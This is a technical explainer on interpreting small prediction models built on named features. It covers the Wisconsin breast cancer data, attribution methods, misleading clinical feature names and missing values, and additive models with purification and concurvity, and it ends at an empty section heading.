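# Explaining small models built on named input features, and testing whether the explanations are faithful

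## What named features settle and what they leave open

Many prediction models used in medicine, lending and engineering are small. A hospital may estimate a patient's risk from age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values, and a lender may estimate the chance of default from a debt ratio and a count of late payments. These inputs are named features, which are variables that people defined and labelled before training. A small model has few features and few parameters. It may be a logistic regression, an additive model (a sum of functions of single features, sometimes with a few functions of pairs) or a neural network with a handful of hidden layers.

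*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give a person explanations in "understandable terms", and recommends drawing those terms from knowledge of the field. A named feature such as "serum potassium" provides such a term, unlike a pixel. The names settle which terms an explanation can use, but not whether it is true of the model, and a false explanation can sound as good as a true one.

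### The Wisconsin breast cancer data

The running example is a widely used medical dataset. Around 1990 William Wolberg, a surgeon at the University of Wisconsin, was diagnosing breast lumps from nine properties of their cells. A physician scored each property under a microscope from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more suspicious cells. Nick Street's *Toward Automated Cancer Diagnosis* describes a first program that computed five similar features from a digitized image. Street and Olvi Mangasarian, both computer scientists at Wisconsin, then worked with Wolberg on the larger set of measurements introduced in *Nuclear feature extraction for breast tumor diagnosis* (Street, Wolberg and Mangasarian, 1993). The public copy, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995), has 569 samples, 212 of them malignant, with 30 features each.

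A thin needle draws a drop of cells from the lump, and a camera on a microscope records part of the stained slide. An operator uses a mouse to trace a rough outline around each of 10 to 20 cell nuclei, and a deformable curve then settles onto the exact boundary of each one. From the boundary and the pixels inside it, the program computes ten quantities: radius, perimeter, area, texture, smoothness, compactness, concavity, concave points, symmetry and fractal dimension. Street's *Xcyt* defines radius as the average length of the lines from the nucleus's centre of mass to points on its boundary, and compactness as the perimeter squared divided by the area, which is about 12.6 for a circle and higher for any other shape. The program summarises each quantity over all the nuclei in the image by its mean, its standard error and a "worst" value, which is the mean of the three largest, giving thirty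 values in total.

Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1997), in *Computerized Diagnosis of Breast Fine-Needle Aspirates*, report that they modelled the features in these data so that higher values typically go with malignancy. An explanation in which large, ragged nuclei push the prediction towards "malignant" will therefore look right to a cytologist almost regardless of what the model does. The data are also easy to classify. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, compared seven quite different classifiers, and all of them scored between 0.987 and 0.995 on AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant sample above a random benign one. Because such different models score almost the same, a high score isn't evidence for any particular explanation of how one of them works.

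### A two-feature model in numbers

Take just two of the thirty features, worst radius and worst texture. From the class averages that Li and colleagues report, they average about 16.3 and 25.7 over all 569 samples. A logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds a constant, and turns the resulting score into a probability:

score = constant + w₁ × (radius − 16.3) + w₂ × (texture − 25.7)

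probability of malignancy = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Gradient descent finds the weights by starting somewhere and repeatedly moving each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the prediction error. With the usual error measure for logistic regression, one step on one sample is:

new weight = old weight − step size × (predicted probability − true label) × feature value

Suppose all parameters start at zero and the first sample is malignant (label 1), with a radius of 18.3, which is 2 above average, and a texture of 20.7, which is 5 below average. The predicted probability is 0.5. With a step size of 0.01, the radius weight becomes 0 − 0.01 × (0.5 − 1) × 2 = 0.01, the texture weight becomes 0 − 0.01 × (0.5 − 1) × (−5) = −0.025, and the constant becomes 0.005. The prediction for this sample rises to 0.54. The texture weight has moved in the wrong direction because this malignant sample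 happens to have low texture, but later samples will mostly pull it back. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the column names, so if somebody swapped the two headings, training would produce the same numbers under the wrong names.

Suppose that training ends with a constant of −1, a radius weight of 1.0 and a texture weight of 0.2 (round numbers, for illustration). The same sample scores −1 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 0, a probability of 0.50. An average sample scores −1, a probability of 0.27. Why do the two probabilities differ?

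An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, meant to measure how much each feature contributed. Here the numbers are +2.0 for radius and −1.0 for texture, which add up to exactly the difference between this sample's score and the average sample's. The average sample is the baseline, which supplies the reference values that stand in for a feature when the method treats it as absent. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give the general rule for a linear model, which is that a feature's attribution equals its weight times its distance from the average. Two widely used methods reduce to this rule here: Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features, and integrated gradients, which sum the gradient along a straight path from the baseline. In a clinical example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*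 by Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%, with age adding 2 points, blood pressure adding 4 and current medication subtracting 1.

Another kind of explanation is a shape function, a curve showing what one feature adds to the output at each of its values. For radius, it is a straight line that rises 1.0 per unit. A what-if explanation shows how the output changes when an input is changed. For example, raising this sample's radius by one unit moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. An explanation can also be a simple substitute model. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018) treats explanations this way, as models that approximate the original but belong to a much simpler class. LIME, the best-known such method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs near one case. The two-feature regression needs no substitute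 because its score is already linear.

All of these explanations are exact and use only the words "radius" and "texture", so an exact explanation in named features is possible.

### What an explanation can be true to

"Exact" meant exact about the model's input-output behaviour, which many attribution methods are designed to describe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists "implementation invariance" among the formal requirements for such methods, which means that two models that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, whatever happens inside them. This requirement is sensible for studying behaviour, but attributions that meet it can't be evidence about the model's internal computation.

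In a logistic regression there is little difference between behaviour and computation, because the formula is the computation. In a network with even one hidden layer, a complete description of the behaviour can leave the computation undetermined. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies a tiny network trained on XOR, the function of two yes-or-no inputs that gives "yes" when exactly one input is "yes". A table of four rows fully describes the network's behaviour. Yet an exhaustive search found 85 different circuits inside the network that each computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, and the search method undercounts. The feature names don't help decide between these explanations, because they label only the inputs and not the hidden units.

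An explanation can also be true to the world the data come from, and confusing this with being true to the model does practical harm. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains logistic regressions and cites interpretability as a reason. A borrower who gets a higher credit line and keeps spending the same amount lowers their debt ratio and improves their score. "Lower your debt ratio and your score will rise" is therefore a correct what-if explanation of the model, even though the borrower is no more likely to repay than before.

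Chen and colleagues show that the two targets can lead to different attributions for the same feature. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). One version of the Shapley value fills in absent features without regard to the known ones and gives BMI a contribution of zero. Another version uses the known features to fill in the absent ones and gives BMI credit, because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use.

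They argue that each version is right for some purpose, and they tested this twice. With a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans, they reset up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to the average. The predicted odds of default fell far more when the ranking came from the version that ignores correlations. With gene measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 known genes out of 1,000, and the version that follows correlations recovered more of the 40. The loan result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the version that ignores correlations ranks features by weight times distance from the average, which is how much resetting each one changes the model's score. The gene result is more informative, but only about a response built as a plain sum of gene measurements plus noise.

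### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how closely the explanation agrees with what a knowledgeable person expects. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps someone do a particular task better. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A faithful explanation can still be of little use to an expert. In the Wisconsin data, "compactness error" measures how much compactness varies among the nuclei of a sample, and it is higher on average in malignant samples. Li and colleagues nonetheless found that a linear classifier gave it a negative weight in all five training runs (median −0.133). The weight describes the model correctly, but a cytologist would expect a positive weight, and can do little at the microscope with a rule that holds only while 29 other measurements, many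 of them correlated with this one, stay fixed.

Lipton gives a human example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. University admissions offices have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when, according to journalists and social scientists, those words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Leadership is a familiar reason for admitting someone, but where it hid discrimination, a rejected applicant would gain nothing by showing more of it.

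The credit given to BMI is useful but not faithful to the model. The model's output does not depend on BMI at all, so an analyst who knows that would expect BMI to get zero credit. But the credit can reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a deliberately excluded feature, which is useful to know if that feature is race or sex. Chen and colleagues concede that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such stand-ins.

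An expert who nods at an explanation has confirmed its plausibility. Whether it is faithful is still anybody's guess.

### Interaction, overlap and bad names

The two-feature model was easy to explain because its score is a sum of separate parts, its inputs are not near-copies of each other, and we assumed that the inputs' names were accurate. In practice, these three conditions rarely all hold at once.

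Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. XOR is the extreme case. Switching one input on raises the output if the other is off and lowers it if the other is on, so no single number or curve can describe that input's effect. Milder interactions are common, and the two-feature regression has one when its output is expressed as a probability instead of a score. The probability is 0.27 for the average sample and 0.50 for the example sample. Changing the radius first adds 0.46, and then changing the texture subtracts 0.23. Changing the texture first subtracts 0.15, and then changing the radius adds 0.38. Both calculations are correct, so any single list of contributions involves a choice about order that the model doesn't determine.

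Overlap between features causes a different problem, because two models can give nearly the same scores but different attributions. The perimeter of a round nucleus is about 6.28 times its radius, so a weight of 1.0 on radius and a weight of 0.16 on perimeter produce practically the same score. One model's attribution would be "radius +2.0, perimeter 0" and the other's "radius 0, perimeter +2.0". Although each is faithful to its own model, neither is evidence of which feature matters more in cancer. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend reading such features as families (nuclear size, contour irregularity) instead of one at a time. Overlap can even reverse the sign of a feature's apparent effect. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency, since the people most at risk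 may also be the most likely to get the vaccine.

A feature's name can also misdescribe its values. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes "concave points" as the number of concave portions of the contour. The "worst" version is a mean of three such numbers, so if they were counts, it could only be a multiple of one third. But in Li and colleagues' table, it averages 0.18 in malignant samples with a standard deviation of 0.05, and values bunched that tightly around 0.18 can't be averages of three whole numbers. The column holds something else, perhaps a proportion. A shape function with "number of concave points" along its axis would therefore misdescribe the cells, even though it represented the model correctly.

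### Lipton's argument about engineered features

In a well-known argument, Lipton challenges the assumption that simple models are the interpretable ones, because their input features may have names that mean little to a reader. He distinguishes several meanings of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably arrives at a single solution. Linear models have a clear advantage in algorithmic transparency. But to match the accuracy of a deep network, a linear model often needs heavily hand-engineered inputs, and a weight on an input that nobody can picture explains very little. The deep network uses raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something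 to the reader. Lipton cites earlier work on clinical time series in which linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence step by step) only with heavily hand-engineered inputs.

The argument is sound within limits. For example, one feature in the Wisconsin data is the standard error of the fractal dimension of the nuclear outlines, and an exact weight on it means almost nothing to most clinicians. How much the argument favours networks depends on the raw inputs. A network on raw inputs has a real advantage when those inputs already have names, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the engineered features are dozens of statistics derived from them. For the Wisconsin samples, the raw input is a photograph, and a single pixel means even less to a cytologist than a fractal dimension does.

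A small model can also avoid part of the problem by using fewer features. The Wisconsin group's own classifier was a single separating plane on three of the thirty features: worst area, worst smoothness and mean texture. Wolberg and colleagues report that it classified 97.9% of 192 new samples correctly. Area is self-explanatory, but smoothness in this dataset is the average difference in length between neighbouring lines from the centre of the nucleus to its edge, so a higher "smoothness" means a rougher outline.

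## Checking what each feature name stands for

Attributions, refits and faithfulness tests all work on columns of numbers, so they don't correct a misleading feature name, such as "smoothness" in the Wisconsin data. Someone therefore has to check the names first. Hospital data need this check most, because hospital records mix facts about patients with traces of what the staff did.

### Asthma and pneumonia

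In the mid-1990s, a project called Cost-Effective HealthCare tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and revisits one of its datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and has 46 features from patients' histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. Neural networks were the most accurate models at the time. On another of the project's datasets, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

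A less accurate program, whose rules people could read, learned the odd rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. In the doctors' account, people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and come in sooner, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Nobody could ethically test this account by withholding the care.

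The asthma column was accurate, but the output's label was misleading. "Risk of death" meant the risk after the treatment such patients usually got, while the project needed the risk for a patient sent home. Caruana points out that an insurer would want to keep the pattern, because an insurer's costs depend on what happens under the usual treatment.

The team knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the network, but rejected the network because nobody could tell what similar patterns it contained. For instance, pregnant women might also get aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them correct it by changing one weight.

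Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, whose curves a person can inspect one at a time. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. In this model, too, asthma lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care is again the reason, but call for further investigation. They would repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero after training, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

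Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem. This may be because the feature list also includes wheezing and chronic lung disease. A model trained without the asthma column could shift part of the effect onto those features, where people are unlikely to look for it.

### When the timing of a test predicts more than its result

A laboratory value gets into the record only if someone orders the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much the ordering alone reveals. They studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year and asked how well each of 272 common tests predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. For each patient and test, they picked one result at random, about 8.9 million in all. They compared additive models that all included age, sex and race. One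 added the test result and its "high" or "low" flag. Another added the hour and weekday of the order and, for patients with an earlier test of the same kind, the time since that test. A third included all of these variables.

The white blood cell count is the clearest example. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally high (91.4%) or abnormally low (93.0%). Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for patients they aren't worried about. The time between tests matters even more. Survival was 78.9% after a normal count taken within a day of the previous one, and 95.3% after a high count taken at least a year after the previous one.

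Having a test in the record, regardless of its result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which include cholesterol tests and other parts of a routine check-up, they were less likely to die.

Agniel and colleagues could model pairs of consecutive tests for 210 of the 272 kinds of test. For 174 of those, the results, the timing or both improved on predictions from age, sex and race, and timing predicted better than the results for 118 of the 174 (68%). That well-known figure depends on having a previous test, because the interval between tests was often the strongest predictor. With single tests, timing and results did about equally well. The best single predictor was the result or its flag for 126 of 248 kinds of test, and the hour or weekday for 118.

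Some of the hour effect may also be biological, since certain blood values follow a daily cycle. The models are deliberately crude, with one kind of test in each. Timing might add much less to a model that already had the patient's diagnoses and medication.

Sicker patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists had graded as having life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those graded healthy.

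### Missing values, filled in or flagged

Most models need a number in every cell, so people fill in missing values, and those values become part of what the column means. The pneumonia data used 0 for any measurement that was missing or assumed normal. Heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and Caruana and colleagues found no recorded rate between 40 and 120, which includes the whole normal range. The model's curve for heart rate still continued across the gap between 40 and 120. For blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, the model lowered the predicted risk when the value was 0, probably because doctors didn't order the test for patients who looked healthy. An explanation for such a patient would give "blood urea nitrogen" as a reason for the low risk, although nobody had measured it.

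Missing values are harder to notice when they are filled with a typical value instead of 0. In *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, Zhou, Luo and Du (2026) predicted thickened heart muscle from electrocardiogram measurements plus age, sex, height and weight. They describe filling missing values with the median, but only 34.7% of their 11,692 recordings had a height. If they filled height the same way, about two thirds of the values for height were the same number.

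Another approach adds a missingness indicator, a yes-or-no column that marks where a value is absent. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, tried such indicators because the absence of a test or prescription often reflects a clinical decision. But these indicators can confuse readers. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, quote a child-welfare expert who saw two parents' missing dates of birth listed as strongly lowering a child's risk, and couldn't imagine why that would protect anyone. The missing dates may only mark a certain kind of case file, without protecting anyone.

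Indicators don't always improve predictions either. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) compared methods on 678 trauma patients, 21.7% of whom had severe trauma, using the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities; lower is better). Separate models for each pattern of gaps scored 0.165, statistical filling scored 0.228, and filling plus indicators scored 0.299. The paper takes the first result as a sign that the pattern of gaps is informative. But predicting 21.7% for every patient would score 0.170, barely worse than the best method, so the result is weak evidence for that interpretation.

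### Composites, categories and codes

A composite score is incomplete when any of its component measurements are missing. The allostatic load index, for example, combines blood pressure, body mass index and laboratory tests into a measure of stress-related wear on the body. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), every patient had a blood pressure reading, but 57% had no haemoglobin A1C (a measure of long-term blood sugar) and over 99% had no C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation). Two patients with the same index could have had quite different measurements taken.

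Composites can also contain information about a feature that the modeller has removed. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a large network on 39 routine tests from 3,905 patients. Retraining without age made almost no difference at their own hospital, but lowered the AUC by 0.024 in an outside registry. Their explanation is that laboratories calculate the estimated kidney filtration rate partly from age, so the network could recover age from it at the hospital but not in the registry, which had no filtration rates.

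One-hot encoding turns a category into a set of yes-or-no columns, and this makes each column's share of an attribution partly arbitrary. Suppose patients come equally from hospitals A, B and C, and a linear model gives these columns weights of 1, 0 and −1. Adding 1 to all three weights and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Now take a patient from hospital A and use the rule that a contribution is the weight times the distance from the average:

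first set of weights: 1 × ⅔ + 0 × (−⅓) + (−1) × (−⅓) = 0.67 + 0 + 0.33 = 1.0

second set of weights: 2 × ⅔ + 1 × (−⅓) + 0 × (−⅓) = 1.33 − 0.33 + 0 = 1.0

The total for "hospital" is 1.0 in both versions, but "hospital C" contributes 0.33 in one and nothing in the other. An explanation should therefore show the total under a single name.

Diagnosis codes have their own problems, because hospitals enter them largely for billing. Agniel and colleagues note that the date on a diabetes code is when a doctor diagnosed the disease, which may be long after it began, and that reimbursement rules can influence which code a visit gets. They cite a finding that financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. When Lübberstedt and colleagues tried their German network on an American hospital database, its AUC for fungal infections fell from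 0.75 to 0.56. Coding rules, payment incentives and patients all differ between the two countries, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects.

A diagnosis code can also be recorded too late to predict the outcome. In *xMICD*, Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) predicted death in intensive care from diagnoses recorded during the same stay. Cardiac arrest was among the most influential codes. They describe this as clinically intuitive, and it is, but for some patients the cardiac arrest was presumably the death itself. One check is to ignore outcomes that occur soon after the measurements. When Lübberstedt and colleagues ignored outcomes in the first 90 days, the AUC for death held steady, while the AUC for bacterial infections dropped by 0.062.

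### A taxonomy of interpretable features

Zytek and colleagues built prediction tools for five groups of users, including child-welfare screeners and surgeons. The screeners used a linear model with more than 400 features. Most of their confusion came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation, even though people had chosen every feature by hand and worded it in ordinary language. Zytek and colleagues also found that only 30 of 106 papers mentioning interpretable features defined the term. They propose ten separate properties instead. The first three in the table matter mainly to the model, the next three to the reader, and the last four to both.

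| Property | A feature has it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | it correlates with the outcome | horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | the model accepts it without error | "colour is blue" as yes or no |
| Model-ready | it has the exact form used in training | normalised horsepower |
| Readable | users know all its words and codes | "age", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | users would phrase it that way | "the child has no siblings", but not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
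| Understandable | it is a real quantity that users can reason about | age, but not log(humidity) |
| Meaningful | users have reason to think it relates to the outcome | horsepower, but not colour |
| Abstract concept | experts combine several columns into a familiar idea | "participation", from videos watched and homework attempts |
| Trackable | users can trace it to the raw data | average heart rate, shown with the original signal |
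| Simulatable | users can recompute it from the raw data | "total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled" |

They also recommend reversing some of the model's data preparation before showing an explanation, by merging one-hot columns, undoing scaling and marking filled-in values.

The taxonomy is a good guide to wording feature names, but it helps less against false ones, because most of its properties for readers depend on what users recognise or expect. "Meaningful" in particular is a form of plausibility. The name "asthma" is readable, understandable and meaningful to any doctor, but it was still misleading. Trackability and simulatability are more useful here because they let someone check the number the name refers to.

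Vatiwutipong and colleagues use these properties to judge xMICD, their method for turning diagnosis codes into features. The American version of the coding system has around 70,000 codes. Yes-or-no columns for groups of codes are easy to read but lose detail. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned so that related codes get similar numbers, predict better but have no names. xMICD tries to combine the two:

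1. For each diagnostic group, it picks the most central code as an "anchor".
2. It uses an embedding to measure how similar each of the patient's codes is to each anchor.
3. For each code, it rescales the similarities so that the closest anchor gets 1 and the farthest gets 0.
4. For each anchor, it keeps the highest value that any of the patient's codes achieved.

In 418,490 emergency visits, boosted decision trees predicted critical outcomes with an AUC of 0.839 from yes-or-no groups and 0.893 from either xMICD or the embedding. With a neural network, the embedding still had the higher AUC, at 0.901 compared with 0.864. For deaths in intensive care, where the data had only 811 distinct codes, trees did as well on the raw codes as on xMICD.

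The feature names are less accurate than they look. Step 3 gives some anchor a value of 1 even if none is close. Under step 4, an extra code can raise a patient's values but never lower them, so every column partly reflects how many codes the staff entered. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean the patient has the disease, but they rated the method's readability themselves instead of testing it on clinicians. An accurate, if clumsier, heading for the "heart failure" column would be something like "relative similarity to heart failure".

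### A definition sheet and three models

The remedy starts with a definition sheet for every feature. Here are two filled in from the cases above.

| | Heart rate, pneumonia data | White cell count, Boston data |
|---|---|---|
| Source | physical examination | laboratory result in the hospital record |
| Unit | beats per minute, except that 0 is a code | thousands of cells per microlitre |
| Time of measurement | at the examination (confirm that this came before treatment) | hour and date of the order |
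| Treatment of gaps | 0 if unmeasured or assumed normal, 91% of patients | no value for the 66% of patients without a test that year |

The source listed for a feature should include any software used to measure it. Zhou and colleagues measured the same electrocardiograms with three programs, and the resulting models were almost equally accurate (0.983 to 0.986), but each had a different top feature. The "concave points" column in the Wisconsin data would fail a check of its unit, because the name suggests a count and the values can't be counts.

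For missing values, *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends Little's test, which checks whether values are missing completely at random. A more direct check is whether missingness predicts the outcome. *ITU-DESC* (2026) does this for a dementia score in 500,410 people. It tests 37 missingness indicators one at a time, with and without adjustment for age, sex, education and other background factors.

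The next step is to fit three models and compare them on new data: one on values only, one on presence or timing only, and one on both. All three should include basics such as age and sex, and a model with just those basics is the baseline. If every gap in the values-only model's data is filled with the same number, a flexible model can still learn from which values were missing. It is safer to use only patients who had the test, or to fill gaps with random draws from the observed values.

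If the values alone predict as well as values and timing together, the feature can keep its name. Agniel and colleagues found this for 26 of their 210 paired tests, including fibrinogen and testosterone. If timing alone predicts as well as both, the column mostly records someone's decision to order the test. This happened for 21 tests, including folate, where an accurate explanation would say "when folate was ordered" instead of "folate".

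The most common result, for 127 tests, was that values and timing together did better than either alone. The modeller should then give timing its own named column, so that attributions can show it separately, and should expect problems if the model is used at a hospital with different testing habits. For the remaining 36 tests, neither improved on the baseline, and the modeller can drop such a feature. Values and timing can also do equally well, with no gain from combining them. They then carry overlapping information, and which of them gets the credit may depend on chance during training.

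These comparisons measure what information the data contain, which may differ from what a finished model uses. In the cancer study, a model given only the number and spacing of measurements reached an average AUC of 0.649, against 0.734 for the full network. Since chance is 0.5, the measurement pattern alone gives well over half of the network's advantage over guessing. But when Lübberstedt and colleagues shuffled which test went into which input, leaving the overall amount of testing unchanged, the AUC fell to 0.57, so the network evidently depended on the values of particular tests.

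None of the three models would have caught the asthma problem, because asthma was recorded correctly and the problem didn't involve a gap or timestamp. To catch such problems, the sheet needs a fifth line stating what staff do when they see the value. For asthma, the entry would have been "usually admits straight to intensive care", which required a doctor's knowledge.

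## Choosing between a model that can be read directly and a network that has to be explained

Once the feature names are accurate, the next step is to choose between a model simple enough to read in full and a network that needs explaining afterwards. The two-feature regression is readable, but it is limited to straight lines. Additive models keep most of its readability and allow curves.

### Additive models and their curves

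An additive model has this form:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few pair terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here b is a constant, each single-feature term is a shape function, and each pair term is a surface that allows for an interaction. In a classifier, f(x) is a score, as in the two-feature regression. Logistic regression is the special case where every shape function is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

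Statisticians traditionally fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees instead. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, use neural networks and gradient descent. Each feature gets its own small network, for example one with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and that feature is the network's only input. Training works like this:

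1. Each small network turns its feature's value into one number.
2. The model adds up these numbers and the constant, and converts the total into a prediction.
3. The prediction error goes back to all the small networks at once, and each adjusts its weights to reduce it.
4. After training, the modeller shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, and adjusts the constant to compensate.

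A network with a single input is easy to describe completely, because anyone can plot its output at every value of the feature. A reader can reproduce a prediction by looking up the patient's value for each feature on its curve, adding the results to the constant and applying the logistic formula. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the plots an "exact" description of how the model makes a prediction. This is correct for the model's behaviour. The hidden units inside each small network remain unexplained, but they affect the prediction only through the curve.

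An exact description of a model can still be wrong about the world. In the pneumonia data, an additive model correctly showed that asthma lowered its predicted risk, but asthma does not itself lower the risk. A model can also have several equally exact descriptions, and exactness does not determine which one to read.

### One function, several exact readings

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are yes-or-no features coded as 1 and 0, and the output is 1 only if both are 1. The function is then x₁·x₂, which looks like a pure interaction. But it can also be written like this:

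x₁·x₂ = 1/4 + (x₁ − 1/2)/2 + (x₂ − 1/2)/2 + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

When both features are 1, the four terms are each 1/4 and add up to 1. When only x₁ is 1, they are 1/4, 1/4, −1/4 and −1/4, which add up to 0. The two sides are equal for every input but suggest different explanations. In the product, neither feature has any effect on its own, whereas in the expanded form each feature adds a half on its own and the interaction then adds or subtracts a quarter. If the features are independent and each is present in half of the patients, the interaction accounts for all of the variation in the output according to the product form, but only a third of it according to the expanded form.

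Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that the same freedom exists in any additive model with pair terms, because a modeller can move effects between the curves and the surfaces without changing a single prediction. They propose a convention called purification, under which a pair term may contain only what single-feature curves can't express. For the table of x₁·x₂, the procedure is:

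1. The row for x₁ = 0 is (0, 0) and the row for x₁ = 1 is (0, 1), so the row averages are 0 and 0.5. Subtract each average from its row and add it to the curve for x₁. The rows become (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5).
2. The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25. Subtract them and add them to the curve for x₂. The rows become (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), and every row and column averages zero.
3. The curve for x₁ is now 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Move that average into the constant.

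The result is the expanded form. When the features are correlated, the procedure may need several passes over the rows and columns, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly.

The averages depend on which patients are in the data. The purified curve for x₁ rises by 0.9 between "no" and "yes" if 90% of patients have each feature, still independently, but by only 0.1 if 10% do. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model and correctly publish very different curves for the same feature. A purified curve should come with a description of the population used to compute it.

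The choice matters on real data too. In a model of California house prices, the raw surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification corrected it. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, and the curve's shape near a value of 50 depended on the assumed population. The changes were smaller in models trained by fitting the single-feature curves before the pair terms.

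As with the two-feature regression, features can interact on one scale of the output but not on another. The product of two positive features contains an interaction, but its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂, which contains none. A modeller who says that two features interact should say whether they do so in the score, the probability or some other version of the output.

### When one curve can imitate another

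Even without pair terms, an additive model's curves may not be unique. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) examines concurvity, which occurs when some combination of curves, not all zero, adds up to the same constant for every sample in the data. Adding that combination to a fitted model changes its curves but none of its predictions for those samples.

The Wisconsin features give an example. The UCI documentation subtracts 1 from Street's formula for compactness (perimeter squared divided by area), so by that definition, for any single nucleus:

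log(compactness + 1) − 2 × log(perimeter) + log(area) = 0

A model could add ten times this expression to its score. Its curves for compactness and area would rise more steeply and its curve for perimeter would fall, but its predictions would stay the same. The relation holds only approximately for the mean values in the dataset, so predictions from those values would change slightly. The altered model's predictions would also differ for what-if questions that break the relation, such as "What if the perimeter were larger and the area stayed the same?"

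The problem can occur even when the input features are uncorrelated. In one of Siems and colleagues' tests, the first feature was a random number Z, the second was its absolute value |Z|, and the target was also |Z|. The two features have zero correlation, but a V-shaped curve on the first predicts the target as well as a straight line on the second. A neural additive model used both features, and their contributions to its prediction had a correlation of 0.92.

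The proposed remedy is to penalize correlation between the features' contributions during training. In the test with Z, the correlation fell to −0.03. On California house prices, the contributions of "households" and "population" had largely cancelled each other out, and with the penalty both shrank to nearly zero. The curve for median income, which overlaps little with other features, hardly changed.

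The penalty raised the typical prediction error on the house prices by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues consider this a small loss, but it is not much smaller than the increase from using an additive model instead of an unrestricted network. On the same data, Agarwal and colleagues measured an error of 0.562 for their additive model and 0.492 for an unrestricted network. The penalty also tends to keep one feature of an overlapping pair and drop the other. When the two are nearly identical, the random starting weights can decide which one is kept, so the cleaner curves aren't better evidence about which feature matters.

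### Equally accurate methods, different curves

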